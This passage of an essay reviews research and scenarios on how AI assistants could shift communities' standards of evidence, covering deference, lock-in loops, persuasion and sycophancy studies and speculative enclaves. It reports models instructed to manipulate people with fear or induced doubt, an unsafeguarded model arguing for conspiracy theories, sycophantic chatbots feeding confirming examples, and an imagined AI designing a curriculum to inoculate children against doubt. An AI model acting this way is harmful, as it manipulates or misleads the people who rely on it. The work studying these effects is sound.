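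An assistant's replies also contain small signs of approval and disapproval, such as "good question" or "that's only an anecdote". A company that adjusts how its model responds to personal stories could change the reaction that millions of people get on the same day, which no villager could do, however respected. Müller also observes that the epistemic styles of highly visible or influential people can help establish a group's norms, and few people are as visible as an assistant that everyone consults. But this argument extends theories about people to machines, and it depends on users caring about a machine's apparent approval as they would about a neighbour's.

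People may not care much whether an AI approves of their reasons. They tend to discount praise from a source that praises everyone, and groups that distrust technology companies might treat an assistant's approval as a reason for suspicion. People also respond to how their neighbours react. If someone tries to settle an argument in a pub by reading out a chatbot's answer, the other drinkers may laugh, and they will remember it.

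On Müller's account, a change is for the better if the new norms lead people to knowledge more reliably than the old ones. The new father therefore gains by swapping a bad norm for a good one, even if he does it only to fit in. Leibo and colleagues focus more on how norms help people live together, though they add that norms can also stabilise bad behaviour. The two aims can conflict. If everyone in a village deferred to one assistant, they might quarrel much less without being any better informed.

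### Slow drift

Standards can also change without anyone adopting a new rule. In remarks 94 to 99 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein says that he inherited his picture of the world, rather than satisfying himself that it was correct, and that he uses it to tell true from false. He compares it to a river in which some propositions harden and become a channel for others that stay fluid. Over time, hard propositions can become fluid again, and "the river-bed of thoughts may shift". He distinguishes the movement of the water from the movement of the bed, but says that there is no sharp division between them. The bank is partly hard rock and partly sand, which the river washes away in one place and deposits in another.

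People may test a proposition at one time and later use it to test other things. For example, they first had to find out that water at sea level always boils at about the same temperature. They could then use boiling water to test thermometers, and if a thermometer gave a different reading, they concluded that the thermometer was wrong.

Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, gives a similar account of concepts such as evidence and fairness. He thinks people form concepts by using them, in response to their needs, and that there is no sharp line between the rule for using a word and its applications. He imagines two languages. In one, the word for music covers all singing, as well as rhythmic poetry, but not purely instrumental pieces. In the other, it covers any tonal composition but nothing purely rhythmic. Speakers of either language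 would call a hymn music, but they would disagree about rap, and neither group would feel that its own word lacked anything.

People's concepts of evidence can differ in the same way. Wee describes an inexperienced researcher who hears about children who showed their first signs of autism soon after a vaccination. She is unsettled, but lets more experienced scientists correct her. A vaccine sceptic treats the same cases as the model of evidence and asks, "If this is not evidence, then what is?" She then rejects statistics about vaccines altogether. Wee sees this exclusion of statistics as a sign of a deep disagreement. By contrast, two scientists who argue about how much weight individual cases deserve still share a concept of evidence.

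A community might gradually move from one concept of evidence to another if the examples its members usually meet changed. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes how AI could cause such a change. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text that people wrote. People adopt some of the models' phrasings and ways of arguing in their own reports and lessons, and eventually use them without a model's help. Other people learn from those reports and lessons, and developers may train later models on them. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this "recursive semantic normalization". It can happen even without retraining, because people also learn from one another. The proposal is conceptual and offers no new data, though the paper cites an estimate that researchers used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

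Some invented numbers show how this could add up. Suppose 10% of school essays support their main claim by writing "experts agree", without explaining how anyone found it out, and 60% of model-drafted essays do. Each year, 5% of the writing that pupils imitate comes from models, and the rest uses the phrase as often as the previous year's essays did. If *f* is the share of essays that rely on the phrase, *u* the share of imitated writing that comes from models and *m* the models' rate, the next year's share is (1 − *u*)*f* + *um*. The share rises from 10% to 12.5% after one year, which few teachers would notice. It reaches 30% after ten years and 42% after twenty, and keeps moving towards 60%.

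Liapis and Panagopoulos insist on comparing any such change with what would have happened without AI. If the phrase would have reached 20% in ten years anyway, perhaps because politicians had made it popular, then models account for only 10 of the 20 points. If models' phrasings match what people would have written without them, the models help sustain an existing habit. Nobody could detect this from the essays alone, because the frequencies would stay the same.

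A phrase can be common without being a standard. For Liapis and Panagopoulos, one sign that a habit has become a norm is that people correct those who depart from it. In the example, this would happen if teachers began to mark down essays that described an experiment but did not mention any experts. A school board could speed this up by putting the requirement in its marking guide. Pupils would then learn the habit from their teachers, and suspicion of AI would not protect them, because they would not know that the habit came from AI.

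Teachers might also find the phrase irritating and cross it out, which would stop the process early. Competing models might favour different habits, though Liapis and Panagopoulos worry that so many people draw on the same few models that their choices all push in one direction. Or pupils might borrow a model's vocabulary without its way of arguing. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that changes in words are the easiest to find evidence for, while changes in what people infer matter more and are harder to detect. So even a large rise in the use of words typical of models would be weak evidence that standards of reasoning had changed.

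When a community's standards change, it is hard to tell learning from corruption. Wittgenstein describes how the riverbed of thought shifts without saying that it ever shifts for the better. Comparing a change with what would have happened anyway can show what caused it, but not whether it was an improvement. Wee thinks people can refine their concepts of the physical world by testing them, as scientists did with the concept of water, and that most people will recognise the sceptic's concept of evidence as weaker because it explains less. He thinks fairness has no comparable test. If so, a community would find it harder to notice drift in its moral standards than in its standards for judging vaccines.

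### Handing over judgement

People sometimes defer entirely to someone else's judgment. Suppose a doctor gets a diagnosis from an AI system with a better record than hers, but she can't reconstruct how it reached the answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two policies she could follow. Under preemptionism, she should replace her own reasons with the system's output, while under the "total evidence" view, she should keep her reasons and add the output to them.

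The case for preemptionism rests on track records. Suppose the system is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and the doctor in 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 23% of cases, and the system will be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. If she always follows the system, she will be right 95% of the time. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen no better than at random, she will be right 87.5% of the time. Her patients would be worse off because she overruled the system, and Lange agrees that irrational scepticism about AI does harm.

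Lange still rejects preemptionism. The system may have missed something, such as a remark the patient made on the way out. If the doctor has set aside her own reasons, she has little left to help her notice a mistake, and AI output often lacks the hesitation that shows a human expert is struggling. Lange thinks she should defer by default but reconsider when the case falls outside the area in which the system has proved itself, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when she has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. If she overruled it only when she actually knew something relevant that it had missed, she could do better than 95%.

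Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, is more concerned about society as a whole. Nobody can understand the grounds for most of what they believe. A commuter who knows no engineering can reasonably cross a bridge because engineers have applied the proper standards. Hila thinks a society needs reliable ways of passing on knowledge and people who understand the reasons in their own field. Engineers who understand the reasons for a building standard can revise it when materials or evidence change.

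According to Hila, the reliability of language models discourages people from understanding things for themselves. If an engineer relies on a model the way a commuter relies on a bridge, her calculations may be as accurate as before, but one fewer person knows why they are right. If this happened across many professions, it could change the standard of justification. Today, an engineer who was asked how she knew a beam would hold would seem to be failing at her job if she replied only that the system is nearly always right. If inspectors and courts came to accept that reply, engineers would no longer be expected to understand why their answers were right, as long as the system was reliable. Hila argues that AI threatens to erode standards in this way, but does not measure whether it has begun to.

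Hila also claimed in 2024 that language models cannot evaluate evidence and only pass on what people have already justified. That description is now out of date, but the argument about people does not depend on it. Even if a system had excellent reasons for its answers, engineers who could no longer follow those reasons would have lost their understanding.

Science may have a particular difficulty here. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from the widely accepted view that scientists who cannot check each other's work need to trust one another, and that only agents who are accountable for what they do can have such trust in each other. Scientists' reliance on AI systems that nobody can fully understand does not fit this view.

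In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) observe that people who once got a list of documents from a search engine, and had to decide which to believe, can now get a single fluent answer from a chatbot. They use "epistemia" for what happens when plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having to judge it. They also argue that language models form no beliefs about the world. Other researchers dispute this, but users could stop evaluating answers whichever side is right.

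People can ask a chatbot for its reasons, and a good explanation might improve an engineer's understanding. But she would need enough training to judge the explanation and an incentive to do so. An engineering firm could provide that incentive by refusing any calculation its engineers could not themselves defend. Hila suggests guidelines for individual users, norms within organisations and, if necessary, legal constraints. However, hospital rules meant to preserve doctors' understanding would harm patients if they led doctors to overrule a better system too often.

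On Lange's account, deference to an AI system is healthy as long as users still weigh their own reasons and keep assessing its reliability. Hila would also want people in each field to understand the basis for what everyone else takes on trust.

### Could AI improve a community's standards?

AI could spread better standards in the same ways. In the example of the school essays, if models usually explained how people had found something out, and pupils usually didn't, that good habit would spread just as fast as a bad one. A child whose parents never explain anything might learn from a patient assistant to ask how people know what they claim to know. If his parents' group distrusts doctors, the new father could ask an assistant about the rash at night, without anyone in the group seeing. These are also conjectures, but they are no less plausible than the gloomier ones.

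New instruments have improved people's standards before. In August 1609 Galileo showed Venetian senators ships through his telescope about two hours before they could see them with the naked eye. The senators could check the telescope by waiting for the ships to come closer, which gave people some reason to trust it on the moons of Jupiter, which they could not see without it. The telescope also widened what astronomers counted as an observation. Hila thinks that computers and the internet can likewise improve collective reasoning by giving people more information and more ways to cooperate, though they have also helped echo chambers form.

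People could test AI in the same way, by checking its predictions where they can before relying on it where they can't. But people who looked through the telescope saw something new and had to argue about what it meant, whereas an assistant's answer usually includes an interpretation. This depends on how people use the assistant, since someone can also ask it for the best evidence against her own view and judge that evidence herself.

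Whether a change counts as learning can depend on whose account one accepts. Suppose a village replaces its oracle, which was right about 22 wells out of 40, with an AI system that is right about 38, although no villager understands how. The villagers have learned something by Müller's test, because their new norm about whom to believe is more reliable. Pritchard would say that they still don't know where the water is if the system could easily have been wrong about the wells it got right. Hila could hardly call the change a loss of understanding, since nobody understood the oracle either. If the village had instead replaced a physicist who was right about 36 wells and could explain why, it would have had two fewer dry wells but lost some understanding.

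On Coliva's account, a lot would depend on how the villagers reacted to the two wells the system got wrong. If they counted these as the system's mistakes, they could still discover that it was getting worse. But if they had learned from the system to blame the diggers, they would go on trusting it even if it became no better than the oracle.

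## What has been measured of AI's effect on how people judge reasons?

Suppose a chatbot persuades a man that his town's water is unsafe. His opinion has changed, but his standards may not have, because he may have learned something about lead pipes that he would always have counted as a reason. To test his standards, someone would have to ask him a new question, such as whether a bus lane will cut traffic, and give him a survey of 2,000 drivers on one side and a confident speaker on the other. If he would have believed the survey last year but now believes the speaker, and similar people who never used the chatbot have not changed in the same way, the chatbot has probably changed how he weighs evidence.

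A good study of changed standards would therefore test people on new topics, some time after they had used the AI, and include a comparison group. Almost no study does all of this. Most measure people's opinions a few minutes after a discussion, on the topic they discussed. Such studies can still show how much influence AI has, and sometimes what people treated as a reason when they changed their minds.

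### Feedback loops and the range of ideas

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots could produce lock-in, in which a set of beliefs, values or standards becomes dominant and very hard to change. This would happen through a loop in which people and models learn beliefs and values from each other, like the loop Liapis and Panagopoulos describe for phrasings and ways of arguing.

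In the mathematical version, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity, such as the depth of a lake. Each person keeps taking measurements. The AI pools everyone's estimates and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence although their own estimates went into it, so they count the same measurements again and again. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where *N* is the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it as a tenth. With 100 people and one AI, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. If both are 0.2, the product is 4, and the group's confidence roughly quadruples every two rounds. Each new measurement adds no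 more than the last one did, so new measurements soon make almost no difference.

In this model, a population could get stuck with a false belief without any change in its members' standards of reasoning. They update their beliefs by the same rule throughout, but they are mistaken about where the AI's report came from. If they found out, they could correct the mistake by a rule they already accept, that nobody should count the same evidence twice.

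Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, all run on the small language model GPT-4.1-nano. The agents began with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the authority ran on the same model as the agents, which may have made agreement unusually likely. The agents also never received new evidence about the topic, which Qiu and colleagues would like to add.

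Their real-world data come from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. For their main measure of diversity, they pick random pairs of concepts and find the smallest branch that contains both. Diversity is 1 if that branch is usually the whole tree, and 0 if the concepts are always identical. If the tree has a million concepts and the smallest shared branch typically has a thousand, diversity is 0.5.

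Qiu and colleagues concentrated on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a GPT model, though some other measures showed no clear effect at one of those dates. Over the whole period, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, perhaps, they suggest, because people were learning to use the models for more things. When they followed the heaviest users individually, the new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two. They call the evidence preliminary and say they are not yet certain why the drops happen.

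Even if new versions did cause the drops, what fell was the range of topics people wrote about. That range can narrow without any change in standards, as when many physicists start writing about the same particle. It can also be wide when everyone shares one standard, as in a village that discusses every subject but settles them all by scripture. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a review of the field, hold that feedback loops between people and AI are already making ideas more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) goes further and argues that language models may standardise how people reason. That would be a change in standards, but we cannot tell from the chat logs whether it is happening.

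### Arguments written by models

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, came closer to studying how people judge reasons. They took 200 answers to common-sense questions, half correct and half wrong. For example, "bedroom" was an answer to where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer (a bedroom is private) and one against it (many people share theirs). People then read one or both arguments and rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 for impossible to 5 for very likely. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 that an earlier study had collected without arguments.

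An argument against a correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points on one set of questions and 1.08 on the other. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. Even an argument for a correct answer lowered its rating, by 0.26 and 0.44 points on the two sets. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this as a hint that it is only plausible. When people read both arguments, the ratings of correct answers still fell by about 0.7 points, and those of wrong answers hardly changed.

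The arguments contained no new evidence, only circumstances that readers could have thought of themselves. So people's judgements, even about bedrooms and radios, depend on which reasons they have just read. But people rated the same answers that the arguments were about, so the experiment cannot show whether the arguments would have changed how they judged a different question the next day. It also included no arguments written by people, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

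Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared talking to a model with reading in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They gave 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India one-sided information about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read it on cards, and the rest chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers instructed the model to promote one option and, in half of the conversations, to also use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear. They recorded whether people strengthened or reversed their view, and whether they would then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

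On policy and investments, chatting with the model had more effect than reading the cards on three of the four measures. But on health, people who talked to the model without the manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards, though the manipulative version got more people to reverse theirs. Akbulut and colleagues think the health cards, which they presented as focus-group reviews, may have been unusually convincing. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every comparison.

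In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had been told to use them and 8.8% when it had not, but the two versions often changed people's minds about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attempts to make people doubt their environment with more. Those attempts come closest to attacking someone's standards, since a person who doubts everything around her has little left to check the model against. But this correlation is exploratory, and nobody tested whether the doubt lasted or spread to other subjects.

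An AI can also mislead people without changing their standards, by selecting what they see. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those given random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the rate among those who used an ordinary chatbot, which tended to supply examples that fitted their existing guesses. Such evidence could mislead even a perfectly rational person, and people may not notice that they are receiving it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of those who talked to a flattering AI described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to one that did not flatter them.

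*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes what people relied on when they checked claims with an AI's help. They reported using the evidence more than anything else (67.8% overall), whether the AI's advice was right or wrong and however certain it was. But the evidence came without named sources, and some people found it more credible if it contained statistics. The study describes standards people already had, which a model could exploit just by adding numbers.

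### Facts and conspiracy theories

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still there two months later. If believers had different standards of evidence from other people, facts should have little effect on them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,193 Americans, designed to find out why the conversations worked.

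Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A model then argued against those reasons, and they rated their confidence again. In the second experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated.

The first experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered confidence by 10.9 points. The drop was similar when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate (11.9) or warned people that the AI would try to change their minds (9.1). It was only 3.8 points when they told the model to persuade people without using facts or reasoned counterarguments. Deference to a machine does not seem to explain the effect. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up by Esther Boissin and others,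 in which the conversations worked about as well on people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

Only about 3% of the models' claims in each experiment were about what counts as evidence. Far more were specific facts, such as that the flag on the Moon had a rod along the top to hold it out. Someone with a truly different idea of evidence should not care about the rod. But many people did, which suggests that standards are shared more widely than talk of deep disagreement implies. This also fits Nguyen's view that members of echo chambers mostly reason by the same rules as outsiders.

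Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and only 23% of those who had started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. Those whose belief did not change may have included people like Connie, who prefers any explanation in which someone intended the event. The participants had signed up for online studies, so the most committed believers may have been missing. The Moon landings are also a recent event, and both sides would investigate them with photographs and documents. Nobody has shown that a conversation of this kind would weaken Henry's belief about the age of the Earth, which rests on scripture.

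*Just the Facts* also comes close to measuring people's standards after they had used AI. About twelve days after one of the 2024 experiments, 623 participants answered six questions about how willing they were to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. The difference between those who had discussed their conspiracy theory and those who had discussed something else was only 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.20). So the conversations had changed what people believed without detectably changing the standard they said they held.

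This result comes from a randomised experiment in which people answered questions after a delay, and the questions were not tied to any particular topic. But the answers were self-reports, and people can keep endorsing a standard in the same words while applying it differently. One short conversation is also very little exposure compared with years of daily use.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could raise as well as lower belief in a conspiracy theory among 3,996 Americans who were unsure about one. A version without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when arguing for it. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it. When the researchers told the ordinary version of GPT-4o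 to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. GPT-5.2, a newer model, mostly refused to argue for the theories.

A shared respect for specific facts therefore does not protect people from invented ones, at least while they have no way to check them. But a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its original level. People who gave up the belief because they learned that its supporting facts were false were still reasoning by ordinary standards.

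Two of the results go beyond the topic of the conversation. People's trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after it had argued for the conspiracy and by 0.37 after it had argued against. Greater trust in AI as a source could affect what they believe about other things. But they gave these ratings right after the conversation, and the experiment had no group that talked about something unrelated. Belief in other conspiracy theories moved in the same direction as belief in the one discussed. Perhaps some people had moved a little towards or away from Connie's way of explaining events. Or they may have drawn ordinary inferences, since someone who now thinks the government hid one thing has some reason to suspect it of hiding another.

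### Do the models have hinges?

Whether people could learn stable standards from AI depends partly on whether the models have any. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested models on five propositions: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, people landed on the Moon, and Madrid rather than Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They regard the first as a hinge in the strict sense because all counting and measuring depends on it, whereas the last is just a fact that fits with many others.

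The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Each model first rejected a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat. Over the next 20 turns, the researchers put it under social pressure and raised general sceptical doubts about whether it could know anything, but never offered evidence about the claim itself. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement on whether it was true.

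Every model gave way at some point, the 2025 models typically within three to eight turns. Some of the 2026 models resisted social pressure that had worked on their predecessors but gave way to the sceptical arguments. They would concede an abstract point about their own knowledge and then extend the concession to the proposition itself. A person with a hinge could admit that she had no answer to the sceptic and still believe that two and two make four, but Sokol and colleagues report that none of the models did this. The models defended a proposition only until they ran out of replies, which is how people usually treat contested claims.

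Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these five propositions were not reliably protected under these conditions. They worked in English. They did not put people through the same conversations, so they cannot say that people would do better. The models may sometimes have been playing along, though the researchers discouraged this and did not count answers that a model presented as hypothetical. A model's answers also do not establish how it represents the proposition internally.

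The scoring was also strict, because the researchers ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any of them. The results therefore don't show how often models fail. Each run was a new conversation in which the model first rejected the false claim, so someone who casually asked about the shape of the Earth would have got the right answer.

On more contested questions, models can change position with much less pressure. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate or read at length, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. The models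 changed position much less often when they researched a topic themselves, in 1.7% of cases for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Grok 4.

These are changes of opinion by the test applied to people, and changing one's mind after a good debate may be reasonable. But they show that an assistant's views can depend on what came earlier in a long conversation. Two people who use the same assistant might therefore get different answers about the same moral problem. Such an assistant would be less likely to impose a single standard on everyone, but it would also be a poor source of stability for someone whose own standards were slipping.

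### A standard that did move

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, show that people's standards for AI itself have changed. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%.

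The same voters became harsher over time, as far as network addresses can identify them, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. But people did not change their minds about which model was better, since in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Chen and colleagues think people's expectations rose as better models came out.

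Because the models stayed the same, a change in the votes could reflect a change in the voters, and the rise remained when the researchers accounted for the kinds of questions people asked. But the change was in how good an answer people required from an AI, which is different from what they count as evidence, and no one randomly assigned people to see better models. People became harder to please, though one might have expected the opposite if plausible language were coming to stand in for justification, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear. Still, someone could demand ever more polished answers without checking any of them.

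### What a direct test would look like

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have randomly assigned people to use AI and then observed how they weigh evidence and sources on new topics. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) comes closest, with a plan to test whether people who have checked claims with an AI's help later judge new claims better or worse without it. One group would see the AI's verdict first. Another would see the evidence and have to judge the claim before seeing the verdict. A third would practise without AI, and a fourth would do an unrelated task.

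Trattner also describes a four-week study by Rani and others. People judged claims more accurately with an AI's help, but their accuracy before they received help in each session did not detectably improve. Over the four weeks, they became less accurate at judging new claims just after using the AI. The study had no comparison group without AI, so something else, such as boredom, may have caused the decline.

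Accuracy is also not the same as a standard. Someone who has become careless and someone who has started to believe whoever sounds most confident could make the same number of mistakes. A study of standards could keep Trattner's groups and delay but measure something else. Before the study, and again a month after people stopped using the AI, researchers would give everyone short cases about unfamiliar subjects, in which two sources disagree. They would vary at random how large a study each source had done, how confident it sounded and how many experts agreed with it. They could then fit a formula such as

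log odds of believing source A = β₁*S* + β₂*C* + β₃*E*,

where *S*, *C* and *E* are A's advantages over the other source in study size, confidence and expert support. The three β's measure how much weight people give to each feature. If the β's changed more among people who had used the AI than in the comparison group, the AI would have changed how people weigh evidence, whatever they said about their standards.

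Suppose both groups initially side with the larger study over the more confident speaker 70% of the time. If the figure later falls to 55% among those who used the AI and to 69% in the comparison group, the AI accounts for about 14 points of the AI users' 15-point drop. The researchers should also ask people what they think good evidence is. If the AI users still said that large studies matter most, their standard would have changed in practice but not in words. A few simple questions about what each source found would help rule out carelessness as the cause.

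The results would be more informative if the researchers gave some people an assistant that keeps citing experts and others one that explains how people found the answer. If each group came to favour its own assistant's kind of reason, that would be strong evidence that people pick up standards from AI. The researchers could also include some cases with known answers, to show whether the new weights led people to the truth more or less often. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a looser version of this check, in which repeated ratings of scientists' control ideas help to separate a change in the raters' criteria from a change in the quality of the ideas.

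*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, counts a person's values as actually distorted only if the person adopted a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it. This cautious rule would miss anyone who changed and was glad of it.

A study of individuals might still underestimate AI's effect. If people take their standards mainly from those around them, someone who uses an assistant for three months among friends who don't will probably return to the friends' standards. A better study would randomly assign whole schools to use an assistant or not, follow the pupils for several years, and also test those who hardly used it. That would be expensive, and keeping the comparison schools away from AI for so long would be hard.

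## What would a community sealed off by its own standards look like?

No experiment has shown AI leading a community to adopt standards by which its members discount every reason an outsider could offer. Writers who worry about this have only described scenarios in which it might happen. In some, many communities each rely on their own AI and judge by their own standards. In others, nearly everyone relies on similar systems and comes to share one set of standards, so few outsiders are left. Yang and colleagues think the feedback loops that are making ideas more alike could also split people into groups, so the two outcomes may have a common cause.

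### Rival assistants

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) tells a story, labelled as speculative fiction, set in a 2028 where people have broadly succeeded in aligning AI. Trump supporters typically use a reasoning system called DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT. A fourth system, DR-BAYSIAN, is the most accurate, but it is slow, expensive and off-putting to talk to, and its users are mostly hedge funds and a few academics. Evaluations keep showing that it is the best, but hardly anyone cares, and DR-MAGA has become very good at making its users distrust DR-BAYSIAN.

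People then give their assistants money to bet on their behalf. At first DR-BAYSIAN wins, and its backers earn a decent amount. Its lead shrinks as all the systems come to agree on precise facts about the near future. Meanwhile, the losing systems develop worldviews that are very hard to test, or in which the bets are invalid or unimportant.

Suppose people ask two rival assistants whether a bridge will open by June, and the assistants bet on their answers. The one that keeps losing such bets can copy the winner's forecasts, and soon both give the bridge a 90% chance and have nothing to bet on. Betting can't remove a disagreement about whether the country is in moral decline, because the two sides can't agree on what would settle the bet, so disagreements of this kind are the ones that remain.

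In Gooen's story, the factions next compete for uncommitted people, because spending money on them is much more effective than spending it on devoted users of a rival system. Eventually most people, especially those with significant resources, are locked in to one system and let it manage what they own. Gooen thinks this matters more than a lock-in of values, because he expects people's ways of reasoning to change their values more than the reverse.

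This comes close to a community sealed off by its own standards. A DR-MAGA user could know that DR-BAYSIAN wins its bets and not think it matters, much as the villagers accept what the geologist says about the cliff. But he would still judge claims about bridges and prices by the same ordinary standards as everyone else.

Gooen's story depends most on the assumption that accuracy gives an assistant little advantage in persuading people, which he lists as an open question. In the conversations that Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied, an unrestricted model was not much more persuasive when it was right. Corrections worked afterwards, but Gooen's users would have to be willing to hear them.

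### Cheap isolation

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described a different route in 2025. He assumes that neither AI systems nor any small group of people seizes power, that most people get a share of the wealth AI creates, and that no government decides how much contact with other views people must have. Even with these assumptions, he isn't confident that events would go the way he describes.

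He expects the outside world to become frightening. AI could try out new ideologies and entertainments much faster than human writers can, and the ones that held people's attention would spread. At present, mainly the very rich attract talented people looking for ways to extract their money, but if AI labour were cheap enough, it would be worth researching and manipulating everyone individually. Parents would then have good reason to want to keep their children away from the outside world.

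AI would also make isolation easier. A church that wants to shield its children today has to vet books and websites, find other curricula and recruit like-minded families, and it often has to accept novels that are worse than the secular ones. AI could write better novels, teach calculus very well without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. Children from isolated communities often struggle to find good jobs, which gives their parents a reason to allow more outside contact, but this would matter less if nobody had to work. If medicine also ended ageing, the elders who made the rules could still be enforcing them a thousand years later. Henry could be one of the Christian homeschoolers Shlegeris imagines in the year 3000, who still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

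A community that needs to filter out evidence, though, is probably not sealed off by its own standards. The village that settles questions about the past by scripture doesn't need filters, and can let the geologist live there for years. Parents who go to great lengths to hide evolution from their children presumably suspect that the children would find it convincing. Members of a filtered community may therefore reason much as outsiders do but from less evidence, so a single leak could change many minds. Teaching could gradually change how they reason. In one of Shlegeris's examples, a pastor asks an AI how his congregation can keep its faith, and the AI recommends a curriculum that inoculates young people against doubt. Children taught to treat an outsider's evidence as a temptation would need less filtering than their parents did.

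The scenario depends most on people being free to use AI in this way, especially with their own children. Some readers doubted that AI companies or governments would allow it. Shlegeris replied that America already lets parents homeschool, and that it would be illiberal for a company to decide how its customers must reflect on their beliefs. He also thought that people would pay for an AI that protected their beliefs unless someone banned it. That seems likely, and a few such customers would be enough to sustain some enclaves.

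### Would people choose to stay closed?

Optimists reply that people would not want this if they thought about it carefully. Homeschoolers would eventually notice that the geological evidence was against them, and with enough time nearly everyone would at least become open to changing their minds. Shlegeris answers that his optimistic friends are generalising from themselves, since they value finding out the truth above most other things. He thinks most people would keep a belief at the core of their identity if it conflicted with a rule such as "believe what you would believe if you were better informed". A devout Christian whose AI told her that her faith was unfounded would find another AI. (His post also led to a dispute about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct.)

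Both sides can find support in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay grants that much moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes, or from errors of reasoning that people would recognise once they were pointed out, which AI should be good at doing. But people may accept only reflection that leaves their starting beliefs alone, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Others may listen and still not be persuaded because they lack the background. The essay gives the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

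Shlegeris is surely right about some people, but he gives no data on how many. Costello and colleagues' results with conspiracy believers suggest that people may guard their beliefs less fiercely than he expects. But few people build their lives around a theory about the Moon landings, and the participants had agreed to the conversation. A church of three hundred could seal itself off even if nearly everyone else preferred to know the truth. The wider splintering that Shlegeris fears would require many more people to share the church's preference.

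### One population, few outsiders

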